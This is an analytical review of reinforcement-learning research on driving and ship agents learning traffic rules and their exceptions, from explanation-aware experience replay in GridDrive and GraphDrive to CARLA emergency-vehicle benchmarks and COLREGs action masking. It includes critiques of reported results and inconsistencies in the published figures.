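Sovrano and colleagues mention ambulances as an example of the exceptions in real regulations, but they give only the size of each ruleset, not its rules. The project's software page, *Code accompanying the paper "Explanation-Aware Experience Replay in Rule-Dense Environments"*, lists emergency vehicles as a type but doesn't give their speed limits. Neither description specifies whether an ambulance may go faster past a school, or whether the simulator distinguishes an ambulance on a call from one returning to the garage.

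GridDrive could at least reward an agent for using such an exemption. Suppose the speed limit on a road were 4 for ordinary vehicles and 10 for an ambulance on a call. If the simulator scales speed by dividing it by 12, an ambulance that kept to 4 would earn 0.33 in each new cell, instead of the 0.83 it would earn at 10. Missing the exception would lose the agent half a point per new cell, a much stronger signal than a brief delay at an occasional red light.

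### Replaying experience by reason

The algorithms in these experiments learn partly from stored experience. After each step, the agent saves the state, its action, the reward and the new state in a memory called a replay buffer. It then updates its estimates with small samples from the buffer, so each experience can contribute to many updates.

As a baseline, Sovrano and colleagues used prioritised experience replay, which replays surprising experiences more often. It measures surprise by the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the agent had estimated for an action and the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. For example, an agent may expect a return of 4 from driving past a school at speed 8 in the rain, but break the limit and get −1. The error has a size of 5, so the agent will replay this experience often. As its estimate falls towards −1,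 the error shrinks and the agent replays the experience less often.

A large error means the agent was wrong, but it does not identify the rule involved. If the buffer is mostly ordinary driving, a few experiences with a rare kind of vehicle may get little attention or be replaced by new ones.

Explanation-aware experience replay groups experiences by the reason for their reward. A function called the explainer uses the culture to label each experience with that reason, and the buffer keeps experiences with the same label in one cluster. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that a football simulator might have clusters for goals, offsides and fouls. The labels affect only which experiences the agent replays. The agent does not observe the labels, and its rewards stay the same.

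The method teaches by example. A driving instructor could tell a learner that 75 is above the limit of 50, or show her several drivers who got a penalty at about that speed. The agent gets only the examples, but the explainer needs the written rule to select them.

Sovrano and colleagues compared four variants:

- HOW sorts experience into two clusters, according to whether the agent was doing better or worse than its recent average. It needs no ruleset.
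- WHY makes one cluster for each explanation. When several explanations apply, the experience goes into the smallest of their clusters.
- HOW+WHY splits each explanation's cluster into better and worse, which gives up to 40 clusters under the Hard ruleset.
- HOW+WHY with equal choice uses the same clusters but picks each of them equally often. Sovrano and colleagues call it "sans simplicity".

HOW, WHY and HOW+WHY are more likely to pick a cluster the higher the total priority of its experiences. All four variants then favour surprising experiences within the chosen cluster.

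Rare explanations also get a guaranteed share of the memory. If the buffer holds N experiences in C clusters, the smallest and largest permitted cluster sizes are:

S_min = N / (C × ξ)

S_max = S_min + (ξ − 1) × C × S_min

The designer chooses ξ, which must be at least 1. With ξ = 1, all clusters are the same size, so a buffer of 16,384 experiences (the size in the code repository's sample settings) divided into 20 clusters would hold about 819 in each. If one explanation accounts for 1% of what happens on the road, an ordinary buffer of that size would hold about 164 examples of it, a fifth as many. With ξ = 3, a cluster may hold between 273 and about 11,200 experiences, so common explanations can take up much more of the memory.

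Sovrano and colleagues warn against too much emphasis on exceptions, but after trial runs they chose ξ = 1 for DQN and TD3. They chose ξ = 3 for the third algorithm, SAC, and suggest that it benefits from experience closer to its current behaviour.

Frequent replay of rare events can also distort what the agent learns. If a manoeuvre usually succeeds but occasionally earns a penalty, an agent that mostly replays the penalties will underestimate the manoeuvre's value. In the version of the paper accepted by *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, Sovrano and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to experiences that the method is more likely to pick. Under the full correction, an experience four times as likely to be picked as the least likely one counts a quarter as much in the update. The sample settings in the repository apply only part of the correction.

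The method cannot replay experience that the agent never had, so the agent still has to discover each exception by trying it.

Later methods choose what to replay in other ways. *ERCI*, for example, looks for causal factors in the agent's recorded experience rather than taking explanations from a ruleset.

### The results

Sovrano and colleagues trained DQN on GridDrive because DQN can handle only a limited set of separate actions. They trained TD3 and SAC on GraphDrive, where steering and acceleration can take any value within a range. TD3 explores by drawing random actions from a fixed distribution, while SAC learns the distribution. Running both algorithms on each of the six GraphDrive tasks gave 12 comparisons, and the GridDrive runs brought the total to 15.

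Every agent trained for 40 million steps. Sovrano and colleagues divided the record of average rewards per episode into 20 stretches of two million steps, found the median of each stretch and reported the highest. The accepted version of the paper has these medians:

| Algorithm and task | Baseline | HOW | WHY | HOW+WHY | HOW+WHY, equal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, GridDrive Easy | 17.13 | 14.84 | 13.68 | 14.70 | 14.88 |
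| DQN, GridDrive Medium | 7.99 | 7.59 | 8.06 | 11.62 | 9.21 |
| DQN, GridDrive Hard | 1.99 | 1.97 | 1.75 | 3.14 | 0.95 |
| TD3, GraphDrive Easy, dense | 75.48 | 0.00 | 88.75 | 103.72 | 84.23 |
| TD3, GraphDrive Medium, dense | 75.48 | 41.31 | 64.80 | 78.34 | 69.36 |
| TD3, GraphDrive Hard, dense | −0.01 | −0.01 | 20.65 | 14.54 | 10.31 |
| TD3, GraphDrive Easy, sparse | 2.65 | −0.04 | 2.61 | 2.55 | 2.47 |
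| TD3, GraphDrive Medium, sparse | 0.34 | −0.04 | 2.54 | 2.75 | 1.84 |
| TD3, GraphDrive Hard, sparse | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| SAC, GraphDrive Easy, dense | 65.90 | 79.46 | 138.81 | 141.11 | 116.39 |
| SAC, GraphDrive Medium, dense | 65.78 | 76.61 | 112.16 | 111.40 | 97.81 |
| SAC, GraphDrive Hard, dense | 26.85 | 22.92 | 32.14 | 32.58 | 17.85 |
| SAC, GraphDrive Easy, sparse | 3.57 | 3.07 | 4.82 | 4.83 | 2.01 |
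| SAC, GraphDrive Medium, sparse | 2.61 | 2.66 | 2.64 | 2.47 | 2.31 |
| SAC, GraphDrive Hard, sparse | 1.15 | 1.53 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.81 |

HOW+WHY beat the baseline in 10 of the 15 comparisons and lost in 4. In the other, TD3 on the Hard ruleset with sparse rewards, no agent learned anything useful. The clearest gain was with SAC on the Easy ruleset with dense rewards, where HOW+WHY more than doubled the baseline's score. The worst loss was with SAC on the Hard ruleset with sparse rewards, where the baseline scored 1.15 and HOW+WHY scored just below zero.

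Scores near zero probably come from agents that hardly moved. An agent that drove off the road immediately in every episode would score about −1, while one that stayed at its starting junction would score 0 because it would receive no penalties or rewards. Under the sparse scheme, an agent could also score 0 by reaching one new junction and then crashing, but its average would be unlikely to stay as close to zero as TD3's did on the Hard ruleset. If these agents did stay put, they had learned to avoid penalties but not to reach new junctions.

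How much the labels helped varied by environment, ruleset and algorithm. In GridDrive, sorting by explanation alone made almost no difference on the Medium ruleset and slightly lowered the score on Hard. DQN improved clearly only when the clusters also separated good performance from bad. In GraphDrive with dense rewards, SAC did about as well with WHY as with HOW+WHY. HOW alone was unreliable with TD3, which scored zero on the Easy ruleset while the baseline reached 75.48.

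Choosing equally among clusters replays every explanation equally often, which a designer might do to help an agent learn rare exceptions. This method scored lower than ordinary HOW+WHY in 12 of the 15 comparisons. On the Hard ruleset, it also scored lower than the baseline, which ignores explanations, for DQN, and for SAC with dense rewards.

Sovrano and colleagues suggest that results were weak with sparse rewards because of how the agent replays experience. If penalties are frequent and more clusters contain penalties than rewards, replaying rare explanations more often mostly means replaying penalties, so the agent gets little practice at making progress. The researchers propose creating more clusters for successful behaviour or arranging the clusters in a hierarchy.

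They call such choices "explanation engineering" and propose it as an alternative to reward engineering, which means adjusting rewards until an agent behaves as intended. The experiments do not compare the two, because the baseline agents had the same rewards as the others. The results support sorting experience by reason over not sorting it, but a better reward scheme might have worked as well or better.

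### Errors in the published figures

The text of the accepted paper does not match the medians it reports. Sovrano and colleagues claim that HOW+WHY raised the score by 57% on GridDrive Medium and 81% on GridDrive Hard, but the medians show gains of 45% and 58%. They also write that their method lost to the baseline only on GridDrive Easy, by 0.4%. The best variant there scored 14.88 against the baseline's 17.13, a loss of 13%. The baseline also narrowly beat all four variants in the TD3 runs on the Easy ruleset with sparse rewards.

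Sovrano and colleagues probably reran the experiments and replaced the medians but left the old percentages in the text. Besides the published medians, their preprint gives another set for the same 15 comparisons, in which HOW+WHY raises the median from 7.76 to 12.19 on Medium and from 2.01 to 3.64 on Hard. Those increases do come to 57% and 81%. On Easy, the baseline scores 16.48 and HOW scores 16.40, a loss of just under 0.5%.

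The same explanation fits the accepted text's claim that neither baseline algorithm learned the hardest task, the Hard ruleset with sparse rewards. This was true in the older figures, where the SAC baseline scored −0.04, but it scored 1.15 in the published ones. A footnote to the SAC row still says that all agents failed, although four of the five medians are well above zero. The footnote evidently belongs to the equivalent row for TD3.

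Another error is harder to resolve. With dense rewards, TD3's baseline has the same median (75.48) and the same range for the middle half of its scores (68.09 to 80.85) on both the Easy and Medium rulesets. Two tasks are very unlikely to produce the same three numbers to two decimal places, so someone probably copied one row over the other. In the older figures, the baseline scored 81.36 on Easy and 0.00 on Medium.

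If the correct Medium score is still close to zero, HOW+WHY made learning possible on that task, rather than improving the score by 4%. However, in the preprint, Sovrano and colleagues credit their method with enabling TD3 to learn under both the Medium and Hard rulesets with dense rewards, while in the accepted version they mention only Hard. This suggests that the baseline did learn Medium in the later runs, but the accepted version doesn't show how well, so the size of the improvement on this task is unknown.

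The older figures still serve as a rough repetition of the experiment. In both sets, HOW+WHY clearly beat the baseline on GridDrive Medium and Hard. With SAC and dense rewards, WHY and HOW+WHY also beat the baseline under all three rulesets in both sets. TD3 learned the Hard ruleset with dense rewards only with the method. Both times, the baseline was best on GridDrive Easy, and HOW+WHY failed with SAC on the Hard ruleset with sparse rewards.

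Other results changed greatly. With TD3 and dense rewards, HOW scored 64.21 on Easy and 22.12 on Hard in the older figures, but about zero on both in the published ones. The correction for frequent replay, which appears only in the accepted version's text, might have contributed to this drop. It cannot explain why SAC's baseline rose from −0.04 to 1.15 on the hardest task, because the baseline does not use the correction. Some other setting may have changed, or the outcome may depend heavily on chance.

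Sovrano and colleagues do not report how many times they trained each agent. The ranges they give with the medians describe variation within one stretch of training, so they do not show how much results would vary between runs. A gap as small as 2.66 versus 2.61 is no evidence that one method is better. The large and repeated gains with SAC are much more convincing.

### Compliance and return

The best scores fell steeply as the rulesets grew, from 17.13 to 11.62 to 3.14 in GridDrive and from 141.11 to 112.16 to 32.58 with SAC and dense rewards. Stricter speed limits also reduce the score a perfect driver could get, and Sovrano and colleagues give no score for a driver that knows all the rules, so the low scores may not mean that the agents understood the Hard ruleset poorly.

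How good the GridDrive scores are depends on whether speed 1 is lawful in every cell, which the published figures do not settle. Suppose that it is, that it earns 1/12 of a point per cell and that an episode is long enough to visit the whole grid. An agent could then drive at speed 1 through the 224 cells beyond its starting cell and collect about 18.7 points without knowing any speed limits. That is more than any agent scored under any ruleset, and about six times the best score on Hard, 3.14. But if some roads are closed to some vehicles, speed 1 would not always be lawful, and 3.14 might be close to the best possible score.

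Scores are also a poor measure of how often agents broke the law. In GraphDrive, an agent that collects 150 points and then speeds in every episode would score 149, beating an agent that collects 140 and never speeds. A separate count of violations would show the difference, but Sovrano and colleagues do not report one.

A count for each rule would be even more informative, because two agents with the same return may fail in different situations, one with emergency vehicles and the other near roadworks. The explainer already attaches a reason to every reward, and the software has an optional setting that records statistics about the clusters. Sovrano and colleagues could therefore have partly broken down the results by rule with the tools they had built.

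Reporting results from the best stretch of training adds to the uncertainty, because the highest of 20 medians overstates the typical performance of an agent whose results fluctuate and hides any later decline. The averages may also include random actions the agent took to explore, so some violations may reflect the training procedure rather than what the agent had learned. The paper describes no separate test with exploration switched off.

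Sovrano and colleagues argue against including the rules in what the agent observes, because even a small rule change could then require extensive retraining. But their own agents learn the rules through rewards, so a new speed limit would presumably require retraining too. They trained each agent on only one ruleset and did not move any to another, so they did not measure how much retraining a rule change would take.

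Most importantly for exceptions and priorities, the traffic rules in these simulators are speed limits. The reward schemes don't cover red lights or penalize anything involving other vehicles, so an agent never has to make way for an ambulance or choose between conflicting duties. The 2022 Cambridge thesis *Explanations for Autonomous Agents* extends explanation-aware replay to several agents that exchange explanations when each observes only part of the situation. Sovrano and colleagues also mention the priorities of sailing boats, but both of their simulators contain only roads.

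## Can driving agents learn when a rule may be broken and when to make way?

The agents that Sovrano and colleagues trained only had to obey speed limits. Other researchers have set harder tasks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In one, an obstacle blocks the lane and the law lets the driver cross a solid line to get past. In another, an emergency vehicle comes up from behind and the driver has to make way. Some systems now manage these manoeuvres much of the time, but the tests rarely show whether the systems can tell these situations from ordinary driving.

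### Crossing a solid line to pass an obstacle

Bogdoll and colleagues built 1,000 CARLA scenarios around the German exception for blocked lanes. Qin's master's thesis on the same work, *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2023), describes them in more detail. Each scenario has an 80-metre route with a vehicle or other object on it, at least 5 metres from either end. The car has to get past the object and return to its lane. Qin used 800 scenarios for training and 200 for evaluation.

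The agent observes a small image from a virtual camera above the road, which shows the car, the obstacle and the planned route. Qin removed the trees so they would not block the camera's view. In the main version of the experiment, the agent chooses one of seven sideways positions, spaced half a lane width apart. If it has already left its lane, it can only hold its position or go back. A conventional controller steers the car along the resulting path at 20 to 30 km/h.

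The agent gets 60 points for reaching the end of the route in its own lane, or 10 for reaching it out of lane. It loses points for driving slower than 10 km/h or faster than 50 km/h, and for breaking any of three rules:

| Rule | Penalty on an ordinary road | Penalty near an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | Full | Full |
| Stay in the lane | Full | One tenth |
| Stay on the road | Full | One tenth |

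In Qin's formula, the lane penalty is the distance driven multiplied by how far the car is from its route. A car that drives 20 metres at one lane width (3.5 metres) to the side loses 20 × 3.5 = 70 points at the full rate, which is more than it gets for finishing. At the reduced rate it loses 7. The reduction can therefore determine whether a detour gains more points than it loses, although the crash penalty also matters.

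The reduced penalty for leaving the road goes further than the law, because the exception that Bogdoll and colleagues cite permits crossing a solid line but not driving onto the pavement.

#### What made the difference

Bogdoll and colleagues had the agent either choose a path, as described above, or control the steering and acceleration directly. They either cut the penalties near an obstacle to a tenth or kept them at the full rate. They tested all four combinations with DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and uses the model's predictions to improve its policy. They also tested direct control, with and without the reduced penalties, using Rainbow, an improved version of the DQN algorithm from the GridDrive experiments. Training lasted 40,000 steps, the first 3,000 on ordinary roads without obstacles.

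| Algorithm | The agent chooses | Penalties near an obstacle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | Steering and acceleration | Full or reduced | Almost no successes |
| DreamerV3 | Steering and acceleration | Full or reduced | Almost no successes |
| DreamerV3 | A path | Full | Frequent successes |
| DreamerV3 | A path | Reduced | Best of the six agents |

Whether the agent planned a path or controlled the vehicle directly mattered far more than the reduced penalties. Reducing the penalties made the agent learn faster and finish somewhat better with path planning, but had no clear effect with direct control. Bogdoll and colleagues trained only one agent for each combination, so some of that improvement may be due to chance.

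The results appear as curves. Qin reports a success rate of more than 70% for the best agent after sufficient training, but the wording is ambiguous and the number seems to come from a curve of average scores. An episode scores 1 if the car finishes in its lane, 0.5 if it passes the obstacle but does not return to its lane, and 0 otherwise. An average of 0.7 could mean full success in 70% of episodes, or full success in 40% and half success in the rest. Each point on the curve averages only 20 episodes.

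#### How much of the exception the agent had to recognise

The software that reduces the penalties reads the obstacle's true position from the simulator, so it does not have to detect the obstacle. It activates the lower rate when the planned path starts or ends within 10 metres of the obstacle, a distance Qin chose largely by intuition. The agent never receives a signal that the lower rate is active, and in evaluation it drives from the image alone, so it has to notice the obstacle and time its manoeuvre. It does not have to work out whether the obstacle justifies crossing the line, because the rewards used in training already reflected that judgement.

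The choice of actions also makes the task easier. An agent that chooses a path cannot choose its speed, so it cannot stop and wait. If the obstacle fills the lane, the agent has to leave the lane or crash. Even the agent with full penalties everywhere, and so no exception to the rule, often drove round the obstacle because it had learned that leaving the lane was better than hitting something.

A driver who understands the exception would also stay in lane when it does not apply. Every evaluation scenario has an obstacle on the route, so the scores do not measure how often the agent breaks the rule needlessly, such as by crossing the line on a clear road. Qin gives one encouraging example, in which the object stood close to the side of the road and the agent passed it without breaking any rule, so the agent evidently did not swerve into the other lane for every object. One run cannot show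 how reliably it made this distinction. Neither description of the scenarios mentions oncoming traffic, which on a real road would often determine whether crossing was safe.

The most common failure was returning to the lane too early and hitting the obstacle. Qin also shows a car that changed lanes too late, and another that left the road to avoid the obstacle and hit something at the roadside. Qin suspects that the variety of objects made it hard for the agent to judge when to move out and back. The rewards may also have contributed, since the agent loses points for every metre out of lane and the full penalty rate returns soon after the obstacle. The reduced penalty for leaving the road might have encouraged the roadside crash. Testing these explanations would require separate runs with each penalty changed.

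### Constant penalties in traffic

Bogdoll and colleagues lowered the penalty when breaking the rule was justified. A simpler approach is to keep the penalties fixed and let the agent learn when breaking a rule is worth the penalty. Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020) tried this in *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, using 40 simulated cars on a network of one-way roads with nine intersections and no traffic lights.

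At each step a driver chooses whether to accelerate, brake or hold its speed, and whether to change lanes. It earns its speed divided by the maximum speed, so between 0 and 1, and loses one point for each of these rules it breaks:

- Do not exceed a speed of 10 (the maximum is 50) in or just before an intersection.
- Keep enough distance from the car ahead to be able to stop.
- Use the rightmost lane, unless there is a car ahead in the lane to the right.

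The penalty for one violation equals the reward for a step at top speed, so a driver's net reward is at most zero in any step where it breaks a rule. Breaking a rule makes sense only if it prevents a greater loss later. A crash carries no separate penalty, but a crashed car stands still and earns no reward.

Talamini and colleagues trained one set of drivers with these penalties and another without them, repeating the training 20 times for each. They used proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The 40 cars in each simulation shared one policy. In one version of the experiment, crashed cars disappeared after 20 steps, and in the other they started driving again.

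In both versions, the drivers with penalties were slower, had fewer collisions and drove at more similar speeds. The researchers then varied the traffic from 10 to 80 cars. As they added cars, collisions kept increasing among drivers without penalties but stayed much lower among those with penalties. However, the total distance travelled with penalties stopped increasing beyond a certain number of cars because the roads were congested.

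The distance rule's formula may explain much of the slowdown. When a driver sees no car ahead, the simulator sets the distance to the next car at 50, the limit of the driver's view. The rule subtracts a car length of 7 and compares the remaining 43 with the stopping distance. The usual formula for stopping distance divides the square of the speed by twice the deceleration, so a car braking at 2 needs more than 43 to stop from any speed above about 13. With this formula, the rule would penalize a driver for going faster than about 13 on an empty road. The published formula multiplies where it should divide, which would lower the limit to about 3. If the researchers' code uses either formula, the distance rule was also a strict speed limit, and slower cars would probably crash less often whether or not they had learned to keep their distance.

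Talamini and colleagues see an advantage in rules that act as guidelines, because a driver might have to overtake where overtaking is penalised when that is the only way to avoid a collision. Their reward scheme allows this. But they measured reward, speed and collisions without separating justified violations from unjustified ones, so the experiment did not examine this case. The penalised drivers also never shared the road with drivers trained differently, which the researchers leave for later work.

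### Rules that require preparation

A driver sometimes has to act well before a rule applies. For example, a car overtaking a long truck on a motorway may get close to a no-overtaking sign with no time to finish passing and no room to move back to the right. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to predict such situations.

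Its motion planner generates many paths for the next two seconds, discards those that are unsafe or physically impossible, and follows the one with the lowest cost. On its own, the planner does not account for anything after those two seconds. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate the return from each position, using robustness, the margin by which the car satisfies or breaks a rule, as the main reward. The planner subtracts this estimate from a path's cost. This lowers the cost of paths to positions from which the car is likely to keep following the rules.

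They chose three German motorway rules. The car must keep a safe distance, although it gets some time to restore the gap if another car cuts in. It must be in the rightmost lane at a no-overtaking sign. It must not drive faster than traffic to its left, unless that traffic is congested, slow-moving or in a queue. The researchers dropped some other exceptions to the last rule because their data lacked the relevant road features.

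The experiment used 100 scenarios from highD, a collection of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. None of the recordings had a no-overtaking sign, so Huang and colleagues added one to each at a random point. They trained the network on each rule separately for 20,000 steps.

The rules also have a ranking, with safe distance first, the no-overtaking sign second and the rule about traffic on the left last. Because the networks were trained separately, none learned from conflicts between rules. The planner can combine several networks if a designer gives each a weight, but the reported results cover one rule at a time, so they don't show whether the system would follow the ranking.

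The researchers mapped the network's estimates along a road with a no-overtaking sign at 300 metres. The estimates for the left lane began to fall at about 230 metres, while a comparison system that used only the current robustness began to react at 250 metres. The network's estimates also fell earlier in the left lane than in the right, which makes sense because a car further to the left needs more time to move over.

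This is a gain of 20 metres, which a car covers in less than a second at 25 metres per second, the speed used for the maps of the other two rules. The comparison may also have been uneven, because the network received the distance to any sign within 100 metres, while the comparison system detected signs only within 50. Some of the earlier reaction could come from this longer range rather than from learning to look ahead.

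The results for safe distance show that a network can predict returns accurately without the car driving well. The network eventually accounted for about 90% of the variation in returns, the best of the three. Yet the average reward for this rule fell from about 300 to 150 early in training and stayed there, possibly because of overfitting, according to Huang and colleagues. Predictions for the rule about traffic on the left remained unstable, which the researchers attribute to the many interactions between vehicles that it involves.

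They did not report how many violations the system committed or avoided. The maps suggest that it assigns low values to some positions before a violation becomes unavoidable, but counting violations with and without the network would be better evidence that the system drives more lawfully.

### Making way for an emergency vehicle

The agents discussed so far could follow or break rules for their own progress and safety. CARLA's Leaderboard, a public test for driving systems, also includes scenarios where the tested car must yield to an emergency vehicle. According to the documentation for ScenarioRunner, the software that runs such scenarios, the emergency vehicle appears behind the car, which has to change lanes to give way.

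The tested car is always the one that yields, so the scenario does not test an ambulance's own exemptions. It also does not cover a driver who can make room only by crossing a stop line, because changing lanes on an open road normally breaks no other rule.

Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, failing to yield to an ambulance multiplies the score for the route by 0.7, the same as running a red light. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* calculate the score differently but also penalize the two violations equally. Under 2.1, a car that blocks an ambulance but makes no other mistakes keeps about 71% of its score. Running a stop sign lowers the score less, and hitting another car lowers it more.

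An overall score therefore gives little information about this one duty. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) separates the share of the route completed from the penalties, which helps distinguish a car that got stuck from one that broke rules. Identifying which rules the car broke requires a further breakdown.

Route completion alone is even less informative, because a car that refuses to make way can still reach the end of the route. The Leaderboard's routes average more than 10 kilometres, so *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) tested its agent on 400-metre sections, each built around one event. The paper describes the agent's route completion as satisfactory in all scenarios, but this does not show that the agent yielded.

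#### Scores on Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, is better suited to isolating a single skill. It has 220 short routes, five for each of 44 scenarios, and groups results into merging, overtaking, braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs (*VECTOR-Drive*, 2026). A route counts as a success only if the car completes it without any infraction (*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, 2026). On a route with an emergency vehicle, success should therefore mean that the car made way, though a failure could have another cause.

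Scores for giving way have risen, but they vary widely even between versions of one system:

| System | Success on give-way routes | Score published in |
|---|---|---|
| TCP-traj | 40% | *CLEAR* (2026) |
| ThinkTwice | 50% | *CLEAR* |
| DriveAdapter | 50% | *CLEAR* |
| DriveMind without belief tracking | 30% | *DriveMind* (2026) |
| DriveMind | 70% | *DriveMind* |

DriveMind's belief-tracking component helps it deal with uncertainty about what other road users intend to do. It raised success on overtaking routes from about 58% to 91%, and on all 220 routes from 41% to 54%. Giving way improved most, which is plausible because it depends on interpreting another vehicle's behaviour.

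These percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests that the give-way group has only ten routes, or two scenarios with five routes each. If one of those scenarios is the emergency vehicle, DriveMind's seven successes could include two to five of the emergency routes, and the three successes without belief tracking could include none to three. The system could therefore have yielded to emergency vehicles on fewer routes with belief tracking (two) than without it (three), even though its give-way score more than doubled. That is unlikely, but only separate results for the two scenarios could rule it out.

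Even separate results would be imprecise with five routes. A car that yields 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of yielding on all five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports 72% success over the whole benchmark, but warns that systems encounter the test towns during training. The benchmark's routes are also only about 150 metres long, with one critical event each. A system can therefore do well without having to recognise an emergency vehicle on an unfamiliar road or after a long uneventful drive.

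#### Which systems learned by reinforcement

Systems tested on these benchmarks often use reinforcement learning indirectly. Many earlier systems on Bench2Drive learned by imitating Think2Drive, an expert driver trained by reinforcement learning. According to *CaRL* (2025), Think2Drive uses DreamerV3, which is also the algorithm that worked best for Bogdoll and colleagues. Like their agents, Think2Drive trained in stages, with the difficult scenarios later. The systems that copied it learned from its recorded driving, so they did not have to discover through penalties that they should make way. More recent systems, including the one with 72% success, learned from a stronger expert, PDM-Lite.

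CLEAR and CaRL, for example, train the driving system directly by reinforcement learning. The give-way score of a system that imitates an expert reflects what it learned from demonstrations, so it should not count as evidence that rewards and penalties taught the rule.

A system that learns to drive by imitation needs enough examples of making way in its training data. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) shows its system, BevAD, moving into slower motorway traffic to let an emergency vehicle pass. A version trained on less data did not do this. Two earlier leading methods also failed, and the paper attributes one failure to missing cameras and the other to too little training data. A car that cannot see behind it cannot yield to a vehicle coming from behind, however well it has learned the rule. The paper illustrates the skill with an example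 and does not give a success rate alongside it.

*TaCarla* (2026) does report separate results for the emergency-vehicle scenario, but they measure how far a predicted path is from a recorded one. The average error was 0.69 for a system called Transfuser, 1.44 for DiffusionDrive and 1.53 for PlanT. At the end of the predicted path, the errors were 1.33, 3.01 and 2.59. If these are metres, an error of 3 could mean that a car stayed in its lane when it should have moved over, since a lane in Qin's scenarios is 3.5 metres wide. It could equally mean that the car changed lanes correctly but at the wrong speed. These errors therefore cannot replace a test of whether the ambulance gets past when the system is driving.

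BevAD's other mistakes suggest that an agent can complete a manoeuvre successfully without having learned the reason for it. Red-light violations occurred in 19% of its unsuccessful runs. In one scenario, it drove through a red light after the pedestrians at a crossing had gone. The researchers suspect causal confusion, in which a system responds to something that usually accompanies the real reason for an action. BevAD may have learned to stop for the pedestrians rather than the light. Similarly, a system could make way for ambulances because it moves over whenever any vehicle approaches quickly from behind, and the emergency-vehicle scenario would still count this as a success.

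## Can ship agents learn the collision regulations?

Scores on the road benchmarks seldom separate rule-breaking from other failures. Krasowski and Althoff measured rule-breaking more directly for ships, using reinforcement learning to train agents in two-ship encounters and a temporal-logic version of the COLREGs that they had written to count how often each agent broke the rules. Agents that learned from rewards alone kept breaking them. An agent whose software removed forbidden actions never did, but neither did agents trained without that software once it was applied to them.

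An international safety code adopted in 2026 requires autonomous ships to comply with the collision regulations (COLREGs), according to Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*.

### The formal rules and their order

The study by Krasowski and Althoff covers the open sea, without traffic lanes or fixed obstacles, and two power-driven vessels, one of them steered by the agent. Five formal rules apply to the agent's vessel:

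| Formal rule | When it applies | What the vessel must do |
|---|---|---|
| R1, emergency | The other ship could hit it within three minutes | Carry out an emergency manoeuvre until the danger is over |
| R3, crossing | The other ship is crossing from the right | Turn right by at least 20 degrees and end the risk of collision |
| R4, head-on | The ships are meeting head-on | Turn right by at least 20 degrees and end the risk of collision |
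| R5, overtaking | It is overtaking the other ship | Turn either way by at least 20 degrees and end the risk of collision |
| R6, stand-on | The other ship has to give way | Turn by less than 10 degrees |

The researchers left out R2, the safe-speed rule. The emergency rule has the highest priority, the three give-way rules rank equally below it, and the stand-on rule comes last.

With times in seconds, the crossing rule reads:

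G(persistent crossing → (F[0, 130] turned right ∧ F[60, 200] ¬collision course))

A crossing is persistent if it is just beginning and would last at least 60 seconds if both ships held their course and speed. The agent's vessel must then turn at least 20 degrees within 130 seconds. At some point between 60 and 200 seconds, the two ships must no longer be on a collision course, meaning that they would not come too close within the next seven minutes at their current course and speed. The 20-degree minimum quantifies the legal requirement that the other crew should readily notice the turn.

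The stand-on rule is simpler:

G(stand-on → (no turn U ¬stand-on))

The formula is weaker than the law, which requires the stand-on vessel to keep its speed as well as its course. An agent that slowed sharply in front of a ship trying to pass ahead of it would still satisfy the formula.

The software calculates every position the other ship could reach in the next 180 seconds, given limits on its speed and acceleration. An emergency begins if any of these positions overlaps the area that the agent's vessel would occupy by holding its course and speed. At the assumed acceleration of 0.045 metres per second squared, a ship could be about 730 metres from its expected position after that time (½ × 0.045 × 180²). The emergency rule can therefore apply while a collision is still very unlikely.

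The formal rules leave out the stage of Rule 17 at which the stand-on vessel may act but does not have to. The agent's vessel must hold its course until the emergency rule applies and then manoeuvre, probably earlier than the law requires.

The order of priority also matters only when the emergency rule conflicts with another rule. Krasowski and Althoff prove that, with two ships, at most one of the crossing, head-on, overtaking and stand-on conditions can hold at any moment. The agent never has to give way and stand on at the same time, so the experiment does not test whether it can choose between those duties.

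### Three agents and two sets of encounters

Dangerous encounters are rare in recorded traffic, so the researchers constructed 2,000 of them and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to testing. The ships start roughly 2 to 3.5 kilometres from the point where they would be closest to each other, at speeds of 3 to 7 metres per second. The agent tries to reach an area about 4.5 kilometres from its start. The other ship follows a nearly straight path at a nearly constant speed and does not react to the agent.

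For a second test, the researchers searched a month of ship-tracking data from three areas off the US coast and found 49 suitable encounters. In each, they replaced one of the recorded ships with the agent's vessel.

They trained three types of agent with proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that Talamini and colleagues used for their simulated cars:

- The baseline agent gets rewards for approaching and reaching its goal, and penalties for collisions, unsuitable speeds and straying from the direct path. Nothing in its rewards refers to the COLREGs.
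- The rule-reward agent also gets a penalty intended to encourage compliance with the COLREGs.
- The masked agent gets the same rewards as the rule-reward agent, but can choose only actions that comply with the formal rules.

They trained ten agents of each type from different random starting points, for three million steps each. Their results therefore depend much less on luck than those from the single driving agents that Bogdoll and colleagues trained.

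### How action masking works

Action masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Here, software tracks which formal rule applies and offers the agent only the actions that comply with it.

When no rule applies, the agent can combine any of seven accelerations with any of seven turning rates. When its vessel has to stand on, it can only keep course and speed. In an emergency, a separate controller takes over. It accelerates if that is certain to take the vessel clear of a ship coming up from behind, and turns 90 degrees if the ships are meeting almost head-on. Otherwise, it steers for a point behind the other ship's stern.

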